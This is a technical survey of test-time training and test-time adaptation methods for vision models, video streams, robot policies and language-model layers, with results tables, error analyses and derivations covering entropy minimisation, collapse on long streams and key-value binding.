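To test the argument against rotation, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for classes that look much the same at any angle. They ran a standard classifier on ordinary ImageNet photos and on copies turned by 90 degrees, discarded classes with accuracy below 60%, and took the five whose accuracy changed least. On corrupted photos of these classes, test-time training with rotation reduced accuracy, while reconstruction increased it. Each class has only 50 images per corruption, so the individual results are noisy, but the overall pattern is consistent with the argument.

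The method also beat probing on two collections of unaltered images. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photos that a standard ResNet-50 classifier gets wrong, and accuracy on it rose from 15.3% with probing to 21.3%. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons, origami figures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and accuracy on it rose from 31.3% with probing to 38.9%.

The gains were much smaller on Portraits, a set of American high-school yearbook photos taken over more than a century, where the task was to predict the labelled gender. Gandelsman and colleagues sorted the photos by year, divided them into four equal parts, trained a head on one of the first three and tested on the last. Test-time training raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.4% when the head was trained on the oldest part, from 76.5% to 76.7% with the second, and from 78.2% to 79.4% with the third. The first two gains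 amount to about 15 and 10 photos out of 5,062, and there are no error bars, so they may be due to chance.

### The bias-variance theorem

The theory behind the rotation method assumes that the two tasks' gradients agree, but it doesn't identify a task for which they would. Gandelsman and colleagues showed that reconstruction itself helps in the case of a linear model.

In place of a masked autoencoder, they used principal component analysis, which is equivalent to a linear autoencoder. It starts from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features of an input vary together, and finds the directions along which inputs vary most. Their set-up has these assumptions:

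- The correct answer depends only on the main direction u₁ of the clean inputs: y = w u₁ᵀx, with w known.
- The variance is σ₁ along u₁ and a smaller value σ along every other direction, and Σ is known exactly.
- The model receives a corrupted input x̃ = Rx, where R is an unknown rotation or reflection.

The fixed model predicts w u₁ᵀx̃. But the corruption also turned the main direction, to r₁ = Ru₁, and the correct answer is w r₁ᵀx̃. The model therefore needs to find r₁, and its only evidence is x̃. Test-time training mixes the training covariance with the covariance of that one input:

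M(α) = (1 − α) Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ

The model then uses the main direction v₁ of M(α) in place of u₁. When α = 0, this is the fixed model, which has high *bias* because it describes only the old conditions. When α = 1, the model uses only one input, which gives no bias but very high *variance*, since a different photo from the same conditions would give a very different direction. In a deep network, starting from the trained weights and taking a limited number of steps acts like an intermediate α. The argument formalises the first of the two explanations in Sun's thesis, that the test input is a rough sample of an unknown distribution.

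The theorem says that some α above zero gives a lower expected error than α = 0. The proof examines what happens when α rises slightly from zero. Averaged over test inputs, x̃x̃ᵀ is the covariance of the corrupted data, and its main direction is r₁, so adding a little of it pulls v₁ towards r₁ on average. Let c = u₁ · r₁ be the cosine of the angle by which the corruption turned the main direction. The expected alignment v₁ · r₁ then starts to increase at the rate

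c(1 − c²)

The rate is positive whenever c is between 0 and 1. For a turn of 60 degrees, c = 0.5 and the rate is 0.375. For no turn, the rate is zero because there is nothing to correct.

The proof shows only that alignment improves, which is weaker than the theorem's claim about error. The update turns the direction using the same input that the model then predicts on, and a small α always makes that prediction larger in magnitude without changing its sign. This reduces the error if the fixed prediction was too small and increases it if the prediction was too large or had the wrong sign. If the inputs are normally distributed and the corruption turns the main direction by almost 90 degrees, the sign is close to random, and the update raises the average error even though alignment improves. The claim about error therefore needs a further condition, such as a moderate turn and a main direction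 that varies much more than the others.

The other assumptions exclude most of the corruptions in the experiments. Unlike a rotation or reflection, blur destroys detail, and random noise is not a fixed transformation of the image. The theorem also excludes rotations of 90 degrees or more, nonlinear networks and masking. Gandelsman and colleagues expected the result to extend to any invertible linear transformation, but did not prove it.

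### Larger models raised the starting point

Better pre-training has since improved these scores far more than test-time training did. In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024), DINOv2 scored 71.4% on ImageNet-A and 74.6% on ImageNet-R with a linear classifier and no adaptation. DINOv2 is a self-supervised encoder in the same size class as the one Gandelsman and colleagues used, but it was trained on 142 million images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 86.9% and 91.1% for a frozen encoder with 7 billion parameters.

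However, large models can still be fragile on damaged images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that glass blur lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a large version of CLIP by 9.4%. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify a photo, it compares the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest phrase. It can do this *zero-shot*, without training on examples of those classes. Much of the recent research on single-image adaptation uses CLIP.

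### Tuning the prompt for each photo

CLIP has no reconstruction branch and wasn't trained to be updated at test time, so changing it for each image is test-time adaptation in the narrower sense. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) keeps CLIP's weights fixed and updates the four vectors that represent the words "a photo of a".

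Their program makes 63 random crops of the test photo, which gives 64 views including the original. CLIP classifies each one, and the program keeps the 10% with the most confident predictions, because a crop may have cut the object out. It averages the predictions of the selected views into p̄ and computes the entropy

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄_c log p̄_c

where c runs over the classes. Entropy is near zero when almost all the probability is on one class. One AdamW step on the four vectors lowers the entropy, CLIP classifies the original photo with the new prompt, and the program resets it. AdamW's need for early stopping does not arise in the same way, since there is only one step.

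Prompt tuning raised average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 57.2% to 60.8%. Averaging 80 handwritten prompts, without any tuning, reached 59.4% and did better than prompt tuning on ImageNet-R and on sketches. Shu and colleagues also tried updating the image encoder, the text encoder or the whole model. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain, and updating the image encoder gave the worst result, although it had worked for masked autoencoders.

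Later benchmarks found small gains from prompt tuning, and little progress since. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, compared eight single-image methods under the same conditions and concluded that the newer ones added little to the 2022 method. Gains in accuracy also often came with worse results on other measures of trustworthiness, such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested more than 20 methods. Prompt tuning raised average accuracy on natural shifts from 57.20% to 59.91%, but only from 25.51% to 25.55% on ImageNet-C, which has the kind of image damage that test-time training was first designed for.

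### Does the gradient step matter?

Evidence on CLIP suggests that most of the benefit comes from looking at many crops, and little from training on them. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) measured each stage separately on ImageNet-A. Selecting the confident views added 18.94 percentage points to accuracy, averaging them added 2.13, and the gradient step lowered it by 0.03.

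Their analysis gives a partial explanation. The gradient of the entropy with respect to view j's score for class c is

−(1/N) Σ_c′ p_jc p_jc′ log(p̄_c / p̄_c′)

where N is the number of views that the program averages and p_jc is the probability that view j gives to class c. The product p_jc p_jc′ is large only if the view is undecided between the two classes. With two classes, a 50–50 view gives 0.25 and a 99–1 view gives about 0.01. The program keeps the most confident views, so it keeps those that contribute least to the gradient. This does not prove that the update is useless, because AdamW's first step depends mainly on the gradient's sign and hardly on its size. Sukumar and Thayasiyam treat the measured −0.03 as the evidence, and it applies only to the optimiser and parameters they tested.

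In tests by Huang and colleagues, more steps did help prompt tuning, raising its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.0% after one step to 56.1% after 20, at about 15 times the computing time. But ZERO, a 2024 method by Farina and colleagues that takes a vote among the confident views and performs no gradient step, scored 56.08% in the same benchmark. Prompt tuning uses the selected views to change the prompt and then predicts from the original photo, so its steps transfer information that ZERO uses directly.

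ZERO's advantage over prompt tuning was greater on SigLIP, a newer model of the same general design, as the table shows.

| Model and adaptation | ImageNet-A, % | ImageNet-R, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, none | 15.3 | 31.3 | Gandelsman and colleagues |
| Masked autoencoder, 20 reconstruction steps | 21.3 | 38.9 | Gandelsman and colleagues |
| DINOv3, none | 86.9 | 91.1 | *DINOv3* |
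| CLIP, none | 47.87 | 73.98 | Shu and colleagues |
| CLIP, prompt tuning | 54.77 | 77.06 | Shu and colleagues |
| SigLIP, none | 45.05 | 89.30 | Sheng and colleagues |
| SigLIP, prompt tuning | 46.73 | 89.86 | Sheng and colleagues |
| SigLIP, ZERO (no gradient step) | 61.81 | 90.48 | Sheng and colleagues |

Adapting to a single image can therefore still improve a strong model considerably, at least on ImageNet-A, but the gain depends on the data. On ten datasets of specialised categories, such as aircraft models and flower species, ZERO lowered SigLIP's average accuracy from 73.89% to 71.41%, and prompt tuning raised it only to 74.12%. These experiments also provide little evidence about reconstruction, which uses a different loss and changes the image encoder.

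Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, compared CLIP's answers before and after prompt tuning and found that fewer than 10% of updates on ImageNet corrected a wrong answer. The rest either didn't change whether the answer was right or turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then skipped the update whenever the predictions on the crops closely matched the prediction on the original photo. This removed about 85% of updates with no loss of accuracy, although the program still had to classify the crops.

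Programs could choose crops better. Sukumar and Thayasiyam studied photos that the averaged prediction got wrong although at least one view was right. Choosing views by confidence gave the correct answer on 20.15% of these photos, compared with 17.17% for random choice and 84.03% for a selector that used the true labels, which no real system has. The gap shows that CLIP often has the right answer among its predictions, but that its confidence is a poor guide to which one it is.

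Resetting after each image is important for prompt tuning. When Huang and colleagues let the updates accumulate across images, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Gandelsman and colleagues nevertheless expected test-time training to have more potential on video, where a model can train on past frames as well as the current one.

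## Keeping the updates along a video stream

Consecutive video frames look much alike, so weights trained on one frame already suit the next, and resetting them discards most of that training. The 2020 experiments on keeping updates between inputs could not test this, because their streams were shuffled photos that shared only the corruption.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, used real videos. They started from a model trained only on labelled photos, a common way to build systems for video, and continued training it without labels as each video played.

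### Two kinds of memory

The main task was segmentation, assigning a label to every pixel. The network was Mask2Former, a leading segmentation model. Its early layers served as the shared encoder f, and the rest as the main branch h. A new decoder g reconstructed hidden patches, as in the masked-autoencoder method. Before release, the whole network was trained on both tasks together, which neither helped nor hurt the fixed model.

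When frame t arrives, the program does the following:

1. It starts from the weights it had after the previous frame, f_{t−1} and g_{t−1}.
2. It draws a batch at random from the last k frames, including the current one, and hides 80% of the patches in each.
3. It takes one gradient step on the reconstruction loss.
4. It segments frame t with the updated encoder and the unchanged main branch.

Wang and colleagues call the carried-over weights *implicit memory* and the window of stored frames *explicit memory*. They set the window length k to 16 frames, which covers 1.6 seconds at ten frames per second. Each new video starts again from the trained weights.

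Gandelsman and colleagues needed 20 steps per photo, but on video one step per frame was enough because the previous frame's weights are a good starting point. The method took 4.1 seconds per frame on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 1.8 seconds for the fixed model.

### Segmentation and colourisation results

The first dataset, KITTI-STEP, consists of driving videos up to 106 seconds long. The network was trained on photos from a different driving dataset with the same 19 categories. Wang and colleagues also filmed and labelled their own dataset, COCO Videos, which has only three videos. Each lasts about five minutes and shows everyday indoor and outdoor scenes as a person walks around.

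The table uses three measures, all out of 100. Average precision (AP) measures how well the model finds and outlines individual objects. Panoptic quality (PQ) also covers background regions such as sky. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap, averaged over categories.

| Method | COCO Videos, AP | COCO Videos, PQ | KITTI-STEP validation, mIoU | KITTI-STEP test, mIoU |
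|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 16.7 | 13.9 | 53.8 | 52.5 |
| Reconstruction, reset after each frame | 35.4 | 20.1 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Window only | 35.7 | 20.2 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Carried-over weights only | 36.1 | 20.7 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| Both memories | 37.6 | 21.7 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Offline, on the whole video | 33.6 | 19.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 |

AP on COCO Videos more than doubled, but memory explains little of that gain. Training on each frame alone, with a reset, already gave 18.7 of the 20.9 points. On KITTI-STEP, training with a reset gave no improvement, and the whole gain came from memory, mostly from the carried-over weights. The reason may be how much the videos differ from the training photos. The fixed model's AP was 44.9 on ordinary COCO photos and 16.7 on COCO Videos, so there was much more to recover on COCO Videos.

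Test-time training makes only a small gain on KITTI-STEP, and simpler methods come close to it. On the validation videos, test-time training added 1.6 points. Averaging predictions over neighbouring frames added 0.4, and voting over 100 altered copies of each frame added 1.2 but needs 100 predictions per frame. Combining either method with test-time training gave most or all of the sum of the two gains.

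For colourisation, the network learned to predict colours from grey photos. The researchers then removed the colour from COCO Videos and compared the restored colours with the originals. Test-time training reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images is from real ones, from 59.96 to 56.47. A pixel-by-pixel measure also improved, though such measures are unreliable because a grey shirt could have been almost any colour. The researchers also colourised ten Lumière brothers films from 1895, which they could judge only by eye. They did not run the version with resets, so the experiment does not show how much memory contributed.

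### Why a little forgetting helps

The offline method in the table trained on every frame of the test video before predicting anything, so it had information from future frames that the online method lacked. Wang and colleagues also used the true labels to stop its training at the best point, often after about 1,000 steps. It still did worse than the online method on every measure, and worse than the fixed model on KITTI-STEP.

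They call the advantage of online over offline training *locality*. In one of their videos, the camera enters a lecture hall. Training on a frame from one second earlier helps because it shows the same hall, but a frame from 20 seconds earlier shows the outside and is no longer relevant. When the whole stream has the same corruption, as in the 2020 experiments, every image is equally relevant, so training on more images is always better.

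Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers shuffled the frames of each KITTI-STEP validation video, online training performed worse than the fixed model. When they lengthened the window, accuracy rose and then fell. The best length differed between datasets, and a window longer than 16 frames would have improved results on COCO Videos. They kept 16 because they had chosen it on the KITTI-STEP validation set and did not want to tune on test videos.

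They also give a bound on the extra main-task loss that remains after training on a window of k frames:

expected extra loss ≤ (1/2α) (k²β²d² + σ²/k)

Here d is the maximum difference between consecutive frames, and β limits how fast the main task's gradient changes as the frame changes. The noise σ² is the variance of the gap between the reconstruction gradient and the main task's gradient. α describes how sharply the main task's loss curves around its minimum.

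The first term is bias. The oldest frame in the window differs from the current one by up to about kd, so its gradient can be wrong by up to about βkd, and the bound squares that error. The second term is variance, which falls as the program averages over more frames. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best window:

k = (σ² / 2β²d²)^(1/3)

The paper's own formula leaves out the 2, which makes the window about a quarter longer but does not change how it scales. If frames change twice as fast, the best window is 37% shorter. If the noise σ doubles, the best window is 59% longer.

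The bound rests on strong assumptions. The two gradients must be equal on average, whereas the 2020 theorem only needed them to point in broadly the same direction. The noise must also be unrelated from frame to frame, which is doubtful when neighbouring frames look alike. The bound describes training to convergence, so it does not cover carried-over weights. It offers an explanation for the rise and fall in accuracy, but it cannot be used to choose a window because σ and β depend on the missing labels.

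### Robots that adapt without rewards

A robot's camera also produces a stream, and the robot's actions affect what comes next. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) studies *policies*, networks that turn camera images into actions. A policy learns from rewards in a simulator, but rewards are usually unavailable after release.

The main auxiliary task was *inverse dynamics*, which means predicting the action the robot took between two successive images. The correct answer is available because the program sent the command. During training, the policy learned from rewards and this task together. After deployment, it took one gradient step on the auxiliary loss at every time step and kept the updates until the end of the episode.

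Hansen and colleagues compared carrying updates over from step to step with resetting after every step, on nine simulated control tasks with changed colours. Carry-over scored higher on seven of them. On a task that involves catching a ball in a cup, the average score was 471 with no updates, 490 with resets and 563 with carry-over. Updating with resets scored higher than no updates on only five of the nine tasks. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result on any single task.

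Longer episodes did not cause obvious drift. With episodes ten times as long, carrying over the updates still improved performance on six of seven tasks and reduced it by about 1% on the seventh. Hansen and colleagues suggested that the policy stayed stable because it kept training on an objective it had already learned alongside the main task.

They also tested a real robot arm, which had to push a cube to a target. On a patterned tablecloth that added friction, it succeeded in 88% of 25 attempts with updates and 64% without, a difference of six attempts. Under moving disco lights, it succeeded in 84% with updates and 72% without.

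The choice of auxiliary task mattered more than carry-over. In a maze game with unfamiliar textures or lighting, updates on rotation prediction raised the score in all four test environments, while updates on inverse dynamics lowered it in all four. Under new lighting, the inverse dynamics updates lowered the score from 239 to −460. Because the game has only a few possible actions, inverse dynamics may be too easy a task for the network to learn anything about the scene from it.

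### Choosing when to adapt

Training on every frame is wasteful when nothing changes. Modi, Noel and colleagues (2026), in *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt*, skip the update on frames that contain little new information. Their network predicts the next frame, and the program computes a surprise score:

S = log(1 + v) × (1 − A)

The term v measures the pixel difference between the predicted and actual next frame, and A measures the similarity between the network's features for the current frame and those for the last frame it trained on. A still camera gives a small v. A shaking camera gives a large v, but A stays near one because the scene is the same, so the score remains low. A cut to a new scene gives a high score. The program updates the weights only when the score is at least one standard deviation above its recent average. It needs the next frame to decide about the current one, so it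 runs slightly behind the stream.

When a frame leaves the window, the method also takes a gradient step that moves the encoder's features for that frame back towards their values before training on it. The method therefore processes three frames at each step instead of the whole window.

On COCO Videos, AP rose from 37.6 for the 2023 method to 45.1, and on the KITTI-STEP test set mIoU rose from 54.3 to 59.5. Modi and colleagues report 0.7 seconds per frame against 4.1 for the earlier method, but their table also lists 1.8 seconds for the fixed model, which does no training. The timings probably come from different conditions, which makes the speed-up harder to interpret.

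They also collected walking-tour videos of up to three hours. On these, the 2023 method got worse after about 50 minutes, while the new one held steady or improved. Carry-over with reconstruction can therefore drift too, although the drift would not be noticeable in five-minute videos.

### Training on the model's own confidence

Reconstruction needs a decoder trained together with the rest of the network. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using the entropy of the model's own predictions as the loss. Entropy can be computed for any classifier that outputs probabilities, so Tent needs no auxiliary task and no change to ordinary training. The rationale is that confident predictions tend to be right. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates.

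Tent changes only the normalisation layers. Each of these rescales a feature x in two stages:

x̄ = (x − μ)/s, then x′ = γx̄ + b

The program recomputes the mean μ and standard deviation s on each batch of test images. It then updates the scale γ and the shift b by one gradient step on the entropy. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's weights, and the rest stay fixed. By default the step comes after the prediction, so it affects only the next batch.

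In its original evaluation, Tent reduced error on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity from 40.8% to 14.3%, compared with 17.3% from recomputing the statistics alone and 17.5% from test-time training with rotation. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, its error was 44.0%, against 49.9% for recomputed statistics. But Tent did badly on one large shift, raising error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers.

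These experiments used shuffled images. On the real videos of Wang, Sun and colleagues, Tent changed every score by less than one point.

### How confident errors reinforce themselves

Take two classes, A and B, and let z be the model's score, positive for A and negative for B. The probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the gradient of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

A step against this gradient moves z further from zero, whether z is positive or negative. If z has the wrong sign, the step makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

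A model can minimize entropy on a single image by giving all the probability to the class it already ranks highest. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues tried to prevent this by updating shared parameters on a whole batch. But the model can also minimize entropy on a batch by putting every image in the same class.

Suppose three images have scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the third belongs to B, and the only adjustable weight is a shift b added to all three scores. The first two images push b upwards, and together they outweigh the third. After six steps with a learning rate of 1, b is 0.59 and the third image's score has become positive. From then on, all three images push b upwards. The loss falls throughout, so it doesn't reveal the misclassification.

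The example also shows why the order of images matters, since a batch with mostly one class moves the shared weights towards that class. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) illustrates this with batches sorted by class. When the first images of a new class arrive, the boundary has already moved past them, so the model misclassifies them. In its experiments, a poor choice of settings could lower accuracy by up to 66 percentage points compared with no adaptation. *Back to the Source* (2022) reports that Tent also fails when the classes are not shuffled, or when images arrive one at a time. Video tends to have both problems, because the same few objects stay in view and the frames arrive one at a time.

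Batch size also affects how accurate the statistics are. If features vary across images with standard deviation s, the mean of n images is off by about s/√n. Recentring on the batch removes the true shift but adds that error, so it helps only if the shift is larger than the error. The shift must exceed s/2 for a batch of four and s/8 for a batch of 64. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves that such a threshold exists for every batch size. The benefit of larger batches levels off. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that Tent's results on CIFAR-10-C changed a great deal between batch sizes of 1 and 16, but much less between 16 and 128.

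### Collapse on long streams

Errors can also build up on well-mixed streams, but the effect takes longer to appear. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) tracked error on ImageNet-C as images arrived and found that Tent got worse after 10,000 to 20,000 of them.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). It applies two corruptions to each image and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other, for example changing from fog to rain. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual benchmark. The mixture of corruptions keeps the fixed model's accuracy constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2% for the three difficulty levels, so any decline comes from the adaptation. They say a method has *collapsed* when its accuracy falls below the fixed model's.

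The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Method | CCC-Easy, % | CCC-Medium, % | CCC-Hard, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics, no gradient step | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is a version of Tent that skips images with uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the trained weights. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their trained values at every step. It still collapsed on CCC, although it had outperformed the fixed model on the shorter benchmark.

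RDumb is ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps, and it beat every other method in the table. Press and colleagues found that ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps and then declines more slowly than it rose. The model therefore recovers quickly after a reset and loses little accuracy. Doubling the interval also made little difference. On a separate set of corruptions, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but it fell to 42.1% with one every 125.

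Of the earlier methods that take gradient steps, only EATA avoided collapse with ResNet-50. EATA did collapse with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% for the fixed model and 50.2% for RDumb. Resetting does not always help, as RDumb scored 8.0% on CCC-Hard with one other transformer, below the fixed model's 9.3%.

Collapse is hard to detect as it happens. Entropy minimisation makes the adapted weights grow steadily, but in experiments by Press and colleagues the growth became sharp only after accuracy had fallen, too late to serve as a warning.

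### Testing the proposed fixes

Liu and colleagues' method, TTT++, stores the mean and covariance of the model's features on the training data. At test time it adds a penalty when the mean and covariance of the test features differ from the stored values, which limits how much the auxiliary task can distort the features. It also keeps a queue of features from recent batches, because one small batch gives a poor estimate of the covariance.

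They proved a lower bound on main-task accuracy that holds when the model solved both tasks perfectly in training and the features match perfectly after adaptation. If knowing the auxiliary label makes one main class 90% likely, accuracy is at least 80%. If it makes no class more than 50% likely, the bound is zero. Rotation therefore gives no guarantee with ten equally common classes, which is one reason Liu and colleagues switched to a contrastive task.

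A more popular fix uses two copies of the model. The *student* trains on the test images, and the *teacher* supplies its targets. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, usually 99.9% old teacher and 0.1% new student at each step, which should smooth out errors. But after n steps, the original weights' share of that average is only 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. A CCC run takes about 117,000 steps with batches of 64, so by the end the teacher is effectively an average of the student's past weights, including their errors.

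In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested this on long streams, most of them made by repeating a standard benchmark 20 times. With one simple teacher–student loss, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 27.3% over a single pass and 7.9% over 20 passes, compared with 18.0% for the fixed model. Freezing the teacher at its trained weights raised these figures to 28.8% and 31.3%. The student can still learn from a frozen teacher because the two receive differently altered versions of each image.

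They then froze the teacher in four published methods and ran each on five long streams with two batch sizes. The original methods ended at least a point below the fixed model in 21 of the 40 cases, and the versions with a frozen teacher did so in three.

However, preventing collapse is a minimal requirement. The table gives some of their results, with the average accuracy over the five streams and the score on CCC, the only stream that does not repeat images.

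| Method | Average, batch of 10, % | Average, batch of 64, % | CCC, batch of 64, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4 | 36.4 | 16.8 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.1 | 46.4 | 27.3 |
| Tent | 14.5 | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| CoTTA | 16.9 | 42.7 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 42.1 | 45.1 | 26.3 |
| AdaContrast | 26.0 | 38.2 | 2.4 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 48.8 | 50.4 | 23.6 |
| EATA | 47.6 | 50.5 | 36.3 |
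| RDumb | 46.2 | 53.3 | 37.0 |

With batches of 64, RDumb still had the highest average three years after its publication. On CCC, none of the four frozen-teacher methods did as well as recomputing the statistics with no gradient step. Freezing the teacher can also lose gains from adaptation. On repeated ImageNet-C, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. Sójka and colleagues argue that the unfrozen version might collapse later, since it misclassified more and more of the images that the fixed model had got right. In a related test, a slowly changing teacher beat the frozen one over 20 passes but fell well below it over 100.

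The order of the data can change which method performs best. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) repeated its experiments on human-action videos, changing only how clips were grouped into batches. On one of its two benchmarks, the competing method BATCLIP was slightly ahead with random batches, but the paper's own method was far ahead when clips arrived sorted by class. When Sójka and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C images by class to varying degrees, the frozen-teacher versions beat the originals on strongly sorted streams but still lost accuracy.

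One refinement of RDumb is to reset only when something seems wrong. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when the entropy or the distribution of predictions drifts, and reports 2 to 3 points more accuracy than fixed-interval resets on CCC-Medium. Each run used a million images, less than a seventh of the full benchmark. Any such trigger must also account for the order of the inputs. If it computes the same value for a shuffled batch and a sorted one, it can't distinguish a stream on which a method like Tent works from one on which it collapses.

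## Network layers whose memory is a model trained on the input

In the video methods, the carried-over weights hold a memory of recent frames, but only as a by-product of adapting an already trained model. In 2024, Sun and colleagues built such a memory into the network itself. They designed a layer that contains a small model and trains it on the sequence as the layer reads it, so that the small model's weights record the earlier input. They tested the layer on text, as a replacement for attention.

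### Why long texts are expensive

In a Transformer, the design behind most language models, attention layers do the remembering. An attention layer turns each token into three vectors, a *query* q, a *key* k and a *value* v, and stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Its output for token t is

z_t = Σ_s v_s exp(k_s · q_t) / Σ_s exp(k_s · q_t)

where s runs over the tokens up to t. This is an average of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The exponentials and the division make up the *softmax*, which lets a few good matches dominate the average. The layer discards nothing, so the 100,000th token needs 100 times as many comparisons as the 1,000th.

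A recurrent neural network (RNN) updates a fixed-size state at every token. The computation per token stays constant, but the network has to compress an ever longer past into the same space. Sun and colleagues measured the consequences for Mamba, a popular recurrent design at the time, using *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Later tokens in a text should be easier to predict because more context precedes them. Across 32,000 tokens, the Transformer's perplexity kept falling, but Mamba's stopped improving after about 16,000. The recurrent layers were faster than attention only beyond about 8,000 tokens, so Mamba's speed advantage began not long before it stopped benefiting from more context.

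Sun and colleagues observed that ordinary training compresses a huge amount of text into a fixed number of weights, and they proposed compressing the context in the same way.

### The layer, one token at a time

The state of a test-time training layer (TTT layer) is W, the weights of a small model f. The layer also has three matrices, K, V and Q, which stay fixed while it reads. When token x_t arrives, as a vector from the layer below, the layer does the following:

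1. It computes the key Kx_t, the value Vx_t and the query Qx_t.
2. The small model tries to predict the value from the key, with loss ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(Kx_t; W) − Vx_t‖².
3. A gradient step updates the state: W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t).
4. The updated model processes the query, which gives the output z_t = f(Qx_t; W_t).

Each new sequence starts from the same initial weights, W₀. The objective in the second step was later named *key-value binding*. The state changes most on tokens whose values the small model predicts badly, and does not change on tokens it already predicts perfectly.

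The objective grew out of reconstruction. In the simplest version, f had to recover a token from a corrupted copy, much as a masked autoencoder recovers hidden patches. The matrix K now corrupts the token by projecting it onto fewer dimensions. V selects which information about the token f should predict, and Q lets the layer look up something different from what it has just stored.

The small model learns something from one token that helps with others. In a language model with 125 million parameters, Sun and colleagues compared the inner loss under the current weights with the loss under W₀, over sequences of 2,048 tokens. The gap widened as the layers processed more tokens, even in the middle layers, where both losses rose because the token vectors grew.

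### How the outer loop learns K, V and Q

The outer loop trains the whole network, including K, V and Q, on next-token prediction, so it also learns the auxiliary task.

This requires gradients of gradients, since the state depends on K and V through an inner gradient step. For a linear model, f(x) = Wx, one can write that step out in full:

W_t = W_{t−1} − 2η (W_{t−1}Kx_t − Vx_t)(Kx_t)ᵀ

The right-hand side contains only sums and products, so software can calculate how a small change in K or V would alter the state and, through it, the network's later predictions. The outer loop adjusts K and V to lower the next-token loss, so a low inner loss is useful only if it improves those predictions.

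Meta-learning usually needs a large collection of datasets, which is hard to assemble. In this design each sequence is a small dataset of tokens, so the outer loop can use the same text and training procedure as any other language model.

### Linear attention and full attention as special cases

Sun and colleagues proved that two existing layers are TTT layers with particular choices of learner. For the first result, they assumed that f(x) = Wx, W₀ = 0, the step size is ½, and the layer uses batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient at W₀ instead of at the latest weights.

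With W₀ = 0 the model predicts zero for every token, so the gradient for token s is

∇ℓ(W₀; x_s) = 2(0 − Vx_s)(Kx_s)ᵀ = −2(Vx_s)(Kx_s)ᵀ

Half a step against each of these gradients gives

W_t = Σ_{s≤t} (Vx_s)(Kx_s)ᵀ

and the output is

z_t = W_t Qx_t = Σ_{s≤t} Vx_s (Kx_s · Qx_t)

This is the attention formula without the softmax, the simplest form of *linear attention*. The query enters only at the end, so the layer can add each value–key product to a single matrix and discard the token. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) concludes that an ever-growing store of keys and values is worthwhile only because of the softmax. Without it, even an unlimited list is no more powerful than one matrix of fixed size.

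The second result replaces the small model with a learner that has no parameters. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard tool in statistics, predicts a weighted average of the answers in its dataset, with weights from a similarity function called a kernel. If the answers are the values Vx_s and the kernel is exp(Kx_s · Qx_t), the estimator becomes the full attention formula. Training this learner means appending a token to a list, and predicting means scanning the list. The equivalence puts attention in the same family as layers that train a small model, but it does not reduce the computation attention needs.

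### Interference and forgetting in a memory of two tokens

A small example shows how the update rule matters. The memory's state W is a row of two numbers. The first token has key (1, 0) and value 3, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 1. Both keys have length 1, and they overlap, with an inner product of 0.6.
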